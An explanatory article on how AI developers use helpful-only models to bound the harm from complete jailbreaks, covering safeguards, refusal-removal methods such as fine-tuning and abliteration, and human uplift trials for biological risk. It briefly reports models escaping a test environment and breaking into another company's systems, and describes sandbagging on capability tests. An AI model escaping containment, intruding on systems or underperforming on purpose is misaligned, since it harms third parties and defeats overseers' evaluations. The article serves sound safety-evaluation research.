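# Helpful-only models as estimates of the harm from a complete jailbreak

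## What is a helpful-only model, and why should it bound the harm from a jailbreak?

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep such versions for testing and research. Testers use them to estimate how much the model could help someone do serious damage, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks, if every protection around the public product failed. Developers often treat this estimate as an upper bound on the harm from a jailbreak. They reason that someone who breaks through the protections ends up with an unprotected model, which is what the testers already had. This reasoning is reasonable, but it depends on premises that testing the helpful-only model can't check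 by itself.

Safeguards are all the measures meant to keep users from getting harmful help from a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for an imaginary developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.) Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that read the user's input or the model's output and block whatever they classify as harmful. The developer also uses identity checks, account bans, reports to the authorities in the worst cases, cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and daily updates that fix known vulnerabilities.

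Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A classifier works outside the model and leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can switch it off for a test. Classifiers can provide much of a system's protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a system on attacks kept out of the classifiers' training. The system refused 14% of them without classifiers and more than 95% with them.

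A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets a safeguarded model to give help it should withhold. A jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next, which hinders an attacker whose project has dozens of steps. Developers worry most about a complete jailbreak, which works on nearly every query in a domain and in effect gives the attacker an unguarded model. Clymer and colleagues call this a universal jailbreak and define it as an easy, mechanical way of rewriting any question so that the answer matches what unrestricted access would give. Sharma and colleagues use the term in much the same way.

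How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over what the same person can achieve without it. Uplift is measured against a counterfactual baseline, which is whatever the attacker would have if this model didn't exist, such as the internet alone or the internet plus the other models already on the market. The more useful those other resources are, the smaller the uplift from the same model. Clymer and colleagues express uplift as the risk with the assistant deployed minus the risk with no assistant at all.

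### Origins and other uses

Helpful-only models began as something close to a by-product of work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In 2021 and 2022, its researchers were training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study of how helpful-only models behave, cites Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022) for that approach. The researchers collected training data for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In one set of conversations, people asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more useful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad replies so that training could discourage them. Training on the helpfulness data alone produced a useful assistant that had never learned to refuse requests.

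Testing for dangerous capabilities is now the best-known use of helpful-only models, because an ordinary model often refuses the test questions, so the results show little about its capabilities. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model's capabilities with its safeguards absent or switched off. Helpful-only models also help to build safeguards. Sharma and colleagues used one to write harmful queries and answers for training the classifiers that block such content, and to generate new attacks to train against. Helpful-only models also provide a standard of comparison. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, graders score each answer that an attacker extracts from the guarded product from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's answer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* adds a more speculative use, training new models to hold different values, which an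 ordinary model might resist.

### Four configurations that reports run together

"The model without safeguards" can mean at least four things, and they don't all remove the same protections.

A model that has actually been given helpful-only training has less refusal training than the product, or none, so its weights differ from the product's. Testers also reach it directly, without classifiers or account bans in the way. A helpful-only model may still have some safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report that accompanied the model's release, describes a simulated influence campaign tested on a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training".

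A production model with only its classifiers turned off has the same weights as the model customers use, so it is equally capable. But it still has its refusal training and may decline part of the test. For the cybersecurity results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic disabled its "production safety interventions", which normally include a probe that reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier. Turning off external safeguards like these does not change the model's own tendency to refuse.

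People can also fine-tune a finished model to stop refusing. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes one recipe, which trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful prompts and mixes in mathematics problems to preserve its general abilities. Another technique, refusal ablation or "abliteration", identifies the internal signal associated with refusing and suppresses it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* provides both kinds of method for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The modified model that researchers test is therefore one that attackers could also build, and they could run it without the developer's classifiers. These methods can overlap with helpful-only training, since a developer may make its helpful-only version by training refusals out of a finished model. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether it did, because developers haven't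 published how they made theirs.

The last option is the raw pretrained model, which has only been trained to predict text. It has no safeguards, but it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it tends to do badly on tests for reasons unrelated to what it knows. It isn't reliably free of refusals either. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained some raw models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics, and several of them then often refused harmful queries, presumably because they had learned to refuse from internet text.

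| Configuration | Refusal training | Classifiers, monitoring, bans | Training to be helpful | Same weights as the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only training | Absent or reduced | Off | Yes | No |
| Production model, classifiers off | Intact | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | Overridden, perhaps with traces left | Off | Yes | No |
| Raw pretrained model | Absent | Off | No | No |

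These labels are used loosely, even within one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted organisations. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a model that "has no safeguards", yet it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In some of the biology tests, refusals risked lowering the scores, so Anthropic took several of the figures from an earlier helpful-only version. "No safeguards" here can therefore only mean something like "without the additional classifiers". TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) has more careful wording for the successor pair, describing Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable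 5.2 with fewer safeguards.

### The argument for the bound

Fix one attacker, with a given level of skill, a given budget of time and money, and a given set of other tools. Write H for the expected harm: the probability that the attacker succeeds, multiplied by the damage that success would do. Now put this same person in three situations. In the safeguarded case the attacker faces the public product and has no way round its protections. In the jailbroken case the attacker faces the same product and holds a jailbreak. In the helpful-only case the attacker has free use of the unrestricted version. The claim is that

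$$H(\text{safeguarded}) \le H(\text{jailbroken}) \le H(\text{helpful-only})$$

The left-hand inequality is easy, because a jailbreak is an extra option and an attacker who gains nothing from it can leave it alone.

The right-hand one works by substituting the helpful-only model for the jailbroken product in the best plan the attacker could carry out with that product. Wherever the plan calls for an answer from the product, the attacker instead asks the helpful-only model in plain words. The answer should be at least as good, and it arrives at least as soon, with no risk that a ban cuts the project short. With everything else unchanged, the plan succeeds at least as often as before, and the attacker may find a better one. If some odd phrasing in the jailbreak brought out an especially good answer, the attacker can send the helpful-only model that phrasing too.

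The main advantage of this argument is that it applies to any jailbreak. A developer has to decide whether to release a product before the public can attack it, and after release far more people will look for weaknesses and share what they find. A bound from the helpful-only model would cover even jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Clymer and colleagues' mathematical model of misuse contains a special form of the same ordering. In their model, the attacker makes the same requests in the same order as with the pre-mitigation assistant and gets them fulfilled, but spends extra time on evasion. The chance of success grows with the time invested. After any given number of weeks, an attacker who has to evade the safeguards is no further along than one who doesn't, so the risk can't be higher. When they simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards, they assume that the assistant will behave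 like the pre-mitigation one. This turns the right-hand "at most" into "equal to", the worst case that the ordering allows.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack would do 1,000 units of damage and the attacker has a 1% chance of success with no model, so the baseline harm is 10. If the chance is 1.2% with the safeguarded product, 3% with a jailbreak and 5% with the helpful-only model, the three values of H are 12, 30 and 50. Subtracting the same baseline from each gives uplifts of 2, 20 and 40, so the order doesn't change. The gap between 30 and 50 could arise because the attacker loses time evading safeguards or because the jailbroken model gives worse answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal performance that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.

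A developer's next step depends on the largest of the three numbers, 50. If 50 is tolerable, the developer could release the product without safeguards against this attacker. If it isn't, the product needs safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The robustness target is how resistant to bypass those safeguards must be to do so.

The argument applies to one fixed attacker, but total risk adds up over everyone who tries to cause harm. A jailbreak that spreads through internet forums might tempt people who would otherwise never have started, and a bound calculated for the original population doesn't cover them. Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulation that a published jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts, which simplifies the calculation but may be optimistic.

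### What the argument takes for granted

A helpful-only model can substitute for a jailbroken product only if it knows and can do everything the product can. But the two models have different weights, and the helpful-only model is sometimes older. In the biology assessment of Mythos 5.1, testers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot (a copy saved partway through training), which Anthropic judged representative of the finished model. If such a judgment is wrong and the product is more capable, a jailbroken product could give an answer that the helpful-only model can't. Helpful-only training can also introduce its own flaws, including leftover refusals.

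The other premises matter when someone tries to estimate H(helpful-only). Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort used to draw out a model's best performance, and the testers' elicitation has to be at least as good as the attacker's. Professionals should be able to match a novice, but Anthropic concedes in its report on Opus 5 that getting the maximum scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process" even for researchers with long experience of these systems. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the product is on sale.

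Testers also have to use the other tools an attacker would have. The argument assumes they do, but in a real test they may not. A model tested only on bare questions may do much better alongside a search engine, specialist software or a second AI model, all of which an attacker can have. The human testers of Mythos 5.1 had web search and research tools along with the helpful-only snapshot, so Anthropic accounted for at least part of this premise.

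Finally, the test has to track real harm. Testers can't ethically run the harmful project, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless, gradable tasks that stand in for it. How well a proxy predicts the real thing is uncertain in each case. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as an earlier model, Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic then gave both models a harmless protein-design project to plan and run alone, asking for 30 designs within 24 hours and a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two attempts. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, and in the other it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing. Three runs is a tiny sample, and Anthropic notes that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. But if the pattern is real, the short tests failed to detect a difference that would matter a lot on long projects,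 including harmful ones.

### The ceiling and the score

The inequality applies to the most harm this attacker could do with unrestricted access and the best elicitation available to them. Nobody observes that maximum. Developers publish a score instead, which measures the performance that particular testers got from a particular version of the model, with particular software and limited time. The score can fall below the true maximum. If it also falls below H(jailbroken), it doesn't bound the harm from a jailbreak, even though the inequality still holds.

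Small changes to a test can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on a benchmark of software exploitation that awards up to 16 flags per task, and the model captured 9.62 on average. When the test software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early, the average rose to 10.14, and there is no reason to think that this simple prompt is the best way to raise the score. After Anthropic revised the software behind a set of virology questions, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic regards differences of this size as meaningless for its risk assessment, which is probably fair, but they do show that a score is only a loose measure of the model's underlying capability.

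Developers know about the gap and try to narrow it. For its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots plus a helpful-only version and reported the highest score that any of them reached on each test, explicitly as an estimate of the capability ceiling. This protects against the case where one version refuses half the questions. It can't make up for a method of elicitation that nobody tried on any version. (Picking the highest of several noisy scores also lets in a little good luck, so a particular figure could err slightly upwards.)

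The invented attacker's three values of H were 12, 30 and 50. Suppose the testers prompt the helpful-only model clumsily, or it refuses a few crucial questions, and they conclude that it would give the attacker a 2.5% chance of success. They would report an expected harm of 25, but a jailbreak actually allows 30. Every step of the ordering argument still holds, yet a developer who published 25 as the most harm a jailbreak could do would be wrong. Excellent testers would have reported 50, which is a valid bound but overstates the jailbroken case by 20. Overstating the harm is the safer mistake, but Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden developers with protections they don't need.

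## How is uplift measured with the safeguards off?

A high test score doesn't by itself show that a model provides uplift, because uplift depends on what a person could do without the model. Measuring it directly requires studies with people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a large study can take months, while developers release new models far more often than that. So developers mostly test the model alone and infer the uplift from the result. Asking the model questions takes the fewest resources, and having it carry out a long task with software tools takes more. Occasionally, developers run a controlled trial in which some people work with the model and others without it.

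Researchers don't fully agree on what they are trying to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes that the model helps and because research communities use it for different questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study of hands-on work, describes uplift as too poorly defined to measure easily. It recommends starting from an explicit account of the threat and measuring success at many points along the way.

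Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes results from all three kinds of test. Both models are old by now, but the card is detailed enough to show how a developer combines the evidence.

### Question benchmarks

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key or a grading guide. Testers score the share of good answers and usually compare it with human experts' scores. One test Anthropic used, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, combined text with images. The model had to pick every true statement about a virology problem and none of the false ones. Experts averaged 22.1%, which Anthropic took as the level for concern. But its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed that level, so the test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from one that was only knowledgeable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations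 of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in June 2025 that models had also overtaken experts on most publicly described multiple-choice tests in this field. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them about two years later.

Harder questions with human graders can also give unreliable results. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for Anthropic, and outside experts graded the answers. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating human experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Opus 4 did better on most of the other biology tests. Anthropic judged the test unreliable because the results depended so much on the graders.

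Even when a helpful-only version answers every question, its score doesn't measure how well a person could use it. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The score also doesn't account for what people could find without the model. A correct answer that anyone could find in ten minutes with a search engine adds nothing to an attacker's chances, yet it counts as much as one that nobody could find.

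### Agentic tasks

In an agentic task, the model gets a goal and a set of tools and works through many steps on its own, and testers score the finished work. For its biology tasks, Anthropic gave the models search and bioinformatics software, studied how they failed, and rewrote the prompts to fix the failures. This is a fair amount of elicitation, more than most question benchmarks involve.

Two long virology tasks each required a model to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and the model succeeded only if it got every subtask right. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds to rule out serious risk on that task and a score above 80% as a warning, with further tests for anything in between. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, against 0.55 and 0.635 for Sonnet 4. The models had five attempts at each task, so the scores suit an attacker who can tell which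 attempt is good, but a novice who can't would do worse than they suggest.

Partial credit can mislead too. In a separate design test, every model met one of the two conditions required for a dangerous design, but none met both at once. The average score across the criteria could therefore have been fairly high even though the risk from any single design was low.

Agentic tasks leave out physical work and whatever a human partner would add or spoil. How much that matters depends on the field. Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, that cyber operations happen entirely on computers, so a model can do most of the job itself. A cybersecurity task can therefore closely resemble a real operation, which makes it more informative but also more dangerous to run. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models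 in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In biology, an agent still needs someone with a laboratory, and computer-based tests don't measure how well that person would do.

### The planning trial with Claude Opus 4

A controlled trial measures how much the model helps people do a task. For its 2025 trial, Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Participants played a would-be attacker and had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups had the same resources plus Claude "with safeguards removed", including its research tool and a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Participants could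 use any software but got no hints about how to use it. Deloitte then graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic summarised these results with an uplift ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend as the standard measure:

$$U = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

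This comes to 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Dividing the rounded percentages gives slightly lower figures. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished one, so 1.70 may be too low.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, as significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less as an acceptable level. The control group averaged 25%, so no model could have reached a ratio of 5 in this trial. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, 0.8 was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The only threshold a model could have exceeded was 2.8, which corresponds to an average of 70% with the model, and the Opus 4 group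 was seven points below that.

Anthropic called this too close to rule out the need for its stricter protections, known as ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under them, although *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company hadn't yet determined whether the model required them. The caution makes sense because the ratio is uncertain, though how uncertain depends on what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation among participants, a rough calculation with nine people per group gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is already a 95% confidence interval around each average, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but the limit of 2.8 is well inside both ranges, so the trial is poor evidence of whether the model fell above or below it.

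The ratio also changes when the graders change their rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.1 for Anthropic's earlier planning trial with Sonnet 3.7. That ratio fell to 1.53 when Deloitte updated its rubric. The ratio changes with the task too. In a later Anthropic trial on a different biology problem, which Vaccaro and colleagues list without a sample size, Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82.

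A more basic difficulty is that these are ratios of marks, while the harm estimate in the ordering argument needs the probability that an attack succeeds. A plan with 63% of the marks doesn't have a 63% chance of working. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the groups with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of them. But if one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, the chance of success might have been close to zero in all the groups. Anthropic writes in the system card that it isn't sure how uplift on a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model.

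Even when success probabilities are known, their ratio doesn't show the starting point. The ratio is 3 both for an attacker whose chance goes from 0.1% to 0.3% and for one whose chance goes from 20% to 60%, though the second increase adds 200 times as much expected harm. When the unaided group scores zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest treating that as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. This seems right for a large group, but in a group of eight, zero successes could easily be bad luck.

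They also recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone, which the Opus 4 trial didn't have, at least as Anthropic described it. This would matter for an upper bound because participants might score lower than the model would alone. Suppose the model could have written a plan worth 75%, and participants lowered the score to 63% by misunderstanding the model or trusting their own ideas. Then a more skilful user would get more out of the same model, and the trial would understate what a jailbreak could give that person.

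### From written plans to the laboratory

Someone with a written plan still has much to do before getting a working result. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols, and found no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, then helped pay for a much larger study.

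*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks with harmless materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks, which included cell culture and molecular cloning, together modelled a longer workflow that worries biosecurity experts. Participants got no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also held irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

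The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). Among all participants, no individual task showed a significant difference. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The cell culture difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

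This result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people succeeded in total, so different outcomes for two or three people could have changed the result. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

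The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that the success rate was 1.42 times as high with AI help. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a cut of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it is still evidence against very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Their example is a ratio of 5, which is well above the interval.

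The finer measurements favour the models more consistently. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. It also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. This helps explain why a planning trial could find a ratio of 2.53 while a laboratory trial found nothing significant. Deloitte's rubric gave credit for each part of a plan that was good, whereas the laboratory's main measure gave none until all three tasks were complete. On a measure with partial credit, the laboratory results lean the same way as the planning results, only less strongly. (And 2.53 falls, just about, inside the laboratory interval.)

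How people used the models probably accounts for some of the rest. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse photographs of their work. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. On the cloning task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to pick up by watching. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their trial measured what an ordinary novice got out of mid-2025 models after four hours of training. It wasn't designed to find the most an attacker could get with better prompting and specialised software, which is what an upper bound on a jailbreak requires.

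Other evidence also suggests that models help most clearly with writing. CSIS cites a study reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. (The odds ratio overstates the effect if it is read as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group did, or 2.7 times the share.) Like the planning trial, this study did not require anyone to carry out the protocol.

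All of these results from human studies come from models that developers have since replaced several times. In a 2026 report quoted by the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It wrote that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". A null result from the summer of 2025 can't establish whether current models could provide that help.

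### Which safeguards were off?

The Opus 4 planning trial almost certainly used a helpful-only model. Anthropic says only "safeguards removed" when describing the trial, but elsewhere in the system card it defines a helpful-only model in nearly the same words and says that it uses one when available. It also says that trusted outside testers need the unguarded version in a few cases like this one, because otherwise nobody could assess the most that the technology can do.

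Hong and colleagues used the companies' regular models with the safety classifiers turned off. These models presumably kept their refusal training, so they are weaker than helpful-only models for bounding the harm from a complete jailbreak. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, since the participants asked about routine techniques and harmless materials, and a model is unlikely to refuse a question about keeping cells alive.

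Some trials leave the safeguards on. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices several models at once and up to 13 hours for the longest computer-based problems, and reports substantial uplift "despite existing model safeguards". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published human studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, reports that novices with models in that trial were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group, with 57 participants. It also includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 people in three groups, which used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a helpful-only version, presumably with one group for each and a third with no model.

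| Trial | People | What they did | Safeguards on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 2024 | 30 | Answered risk-related questions | On for one version, off for the other | No significant uplift |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Wrote a plan in two days | Removed, probably by helpful-only training | 2.53 times the average score |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 | Eight weeks of practical work | Classifiers off, refusal training presumably intact | No significant difference in completion |
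| Computer-based trial | 57 | Solved biology problems | On | 4.16 times the accuracy |

The highest ratio in the table comes from the trial with the safeguards on, but the tasks, grading and participants differed so much between studies that these differences outweigh any effect of the safeguards. Comparing ratios across studies therefore shows very little about how much harm the safeguards prevent. The Claude 3 trial had the right design for that question, because its groups differed only in the version of the model. But with ten people in each group, it could only have detected a very large effect.

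A developer may combine results from different model configurations into a single score on automated tests. For one of the long virology tasks, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 for a part that the main model had refused, and combined the results. For the other task, it tried helpful-only versions of both models and found that the finished models, with their safeguards, scored higher. Combining the best results makes sense for finding the highest capability, but the combined score doesn't describe any model that someone could use.

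Anthropic's 2026 system cards continue this practice. The cybersecurity tests ran with production safeguards off, the biology tests used the best of several versions, and the influence campaign test used a model with reduced safety training. Each choice is defensible for its own test, but a reader who wants to compare the risks has to check what "without safeguards" meant in each one.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

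A figure for the unguarded model gives an idea of how bad a complete jailbreak could be, and nothing about how likely one is. Tests of the public version have the opposite weakness. They show how often it helps with harmful requests today, but someone may find a new jailbreak tomorrow. For this reason Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, treat results from the public version as only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. They argue that companies should publish both, because the right decision depends on the combination:

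| | Public version reliably refuses | Public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded version lacks dangerous capabilities | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Unguarded version has dangerous capabilities | May be safe through a controlled interface, if the company protects the weights and limits fine-tuning | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

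They tried this on four models of the time. As outsiders, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the public models almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally capable, with 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and were less capable, with 55% and 45% accuracy. If 60% accuracy were the limit, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while o1, though about equally capable, could be acceptable behind a controlled interface.

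This demonstrates the logic well, but it is a limited measurement, and Bowen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Thirty-nine questions are few, answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is very different from building a weapon, and the compliance figures come from plain requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak.

Their early 2025 survey of company reports found large gaps. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, and it reported more frequent refusals but gave no rate. Meta wrote only one sentence about CBRN uplift from Llama 3.1, saying it had detected no meaningful uplift, and didn't say whether safeguards were on. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models supposedly running "without guardrails" kept refusing. Anthropic did test a "low-refusal" version for CBRN risks, but it didn't define the term and published no matching results for the safeguarded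 product. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of dangerous-capability tests, with or without safeguards. OpenAI's reporting was the best, because it gave specific figures for o1 before and after mitigation. Independent evaluators, including the UK institute and the research organisation METR, mostly tested the public versions, perhaps because the companies didn't give them anything else.

Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, so if the unguarded model can't do anything dangerous, there is no need to test how often the public model refuses. They answer that the refusal results help the company prepare for a later model that is dangerous. This is true, but it's a better reason to run the tests at some point than to require them for every release. The case for testing the unguarded model is stronger, because a company that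 relies on its safeguards can't know that they will work and needs some idea of what happens if they fail.

Another practical objection is that a company without a helpful-only version would have to build one, and that model would be more dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues think good security and restricted access can deal with this risk. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, that seems a little too optimistic, since OpenAI's own test environment failed to contain the models inside it.

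Reporting has improved since that survey, most visibly at Anthropic. The Opus 4 system card, published a few months later, describes biodefence specialists questioning both the helpful-only and the standard versions over three days. The 2026 cards give scores for versions without safeguards and refusal rates for released models, though the labels are still imprecise. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies also asked for a comparison of a model's risk with and without its mitigations, a request that Bowen and colleagues noted with approval.

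Human trials remain the weakest part. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an indicator covering seven companies that July, credited only Anthropic with one. (OpenAI and Meta had both run human studies of earlier models, which the indicator presumably didn't count.) In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a table of nine public entries on large language models and harmful tasks, five of them Anthropic's. Four of the nine had no sample size, and only one, OpenAI's study of biological research tasks with 100 participants, came with public data. The table is a little harsh on the Opus 4 trial, for which Anthropic did state a group size, but outsiders still can't check most of these results.

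Companies withhold detail mainly because a full account of which steps a model got right, and where it failed, could help an attacker. Anthropic keeps some CBRN thresholds and results out of its public reports for this reason but shares the complete assessment with its external testing partners. For nuclear risks, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models and gives the company only general metrics and guidance, to protect classified information. Bowen and colleagues accept that some secrecy is necessary. Where full publication is too risky, they propose that companies share their methods and results confidentially with government AI institutes, which would then publish summaries.

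This justifies withholding the questions, the answers and sometimes the scores, but it doesn't obviously justify leaving out which safeguards were off, how many people took part or what a ± means. Those details wouldn't help an attacker, and without them a reader can't tell whether a reported figure is near the upper bound.

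## Is a helpful-only model as capable as the model it stands in for?

A helpful-only model gives an upper bound on the harm from a complete jailbreak only if it can do everything the product can, which is sometimes not the case. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the finished 2025 models scored higher than their helpful-only versions.

If the helpful-only model is more capable than the product, it still gives an upper bound on the harm from a complete jailbreak, though a looser one. If it is less capable, the actual harm could exceed the estimate, and the developer could not tell this from the test results.

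### How the two versions come to differ

A helpful-only version made from an early snapshot lacks the product's later training. That training often improves how a model uses tools and plans long tasks, so the helpful-only version could have as much biology knowledge as the product and still do worse on a project that takes a day. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran all their tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss on a near-final snapshot. They considered it about as capable as the released model, but they warn that their figures aren't exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the release. Developers also probably put less finishing work into a helpful-only version, since it is for a few dozen testers rather than millions of customers.

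Leftover refusals also lower the score, especially on long tasks. Suppose a helpful-only model refuses 2% of steps at random, and one refusal ruins the task. Refusals would then ruin about 45% of 30-step tasks. Refusals can also hide a difference between models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but that the two were about equal with safeguards. A helpful-only model that still refused some requests could hide an improvement in the same way.

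A model might also recognise a test of dangerous capabilities and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberate error looks like an ordinary one.

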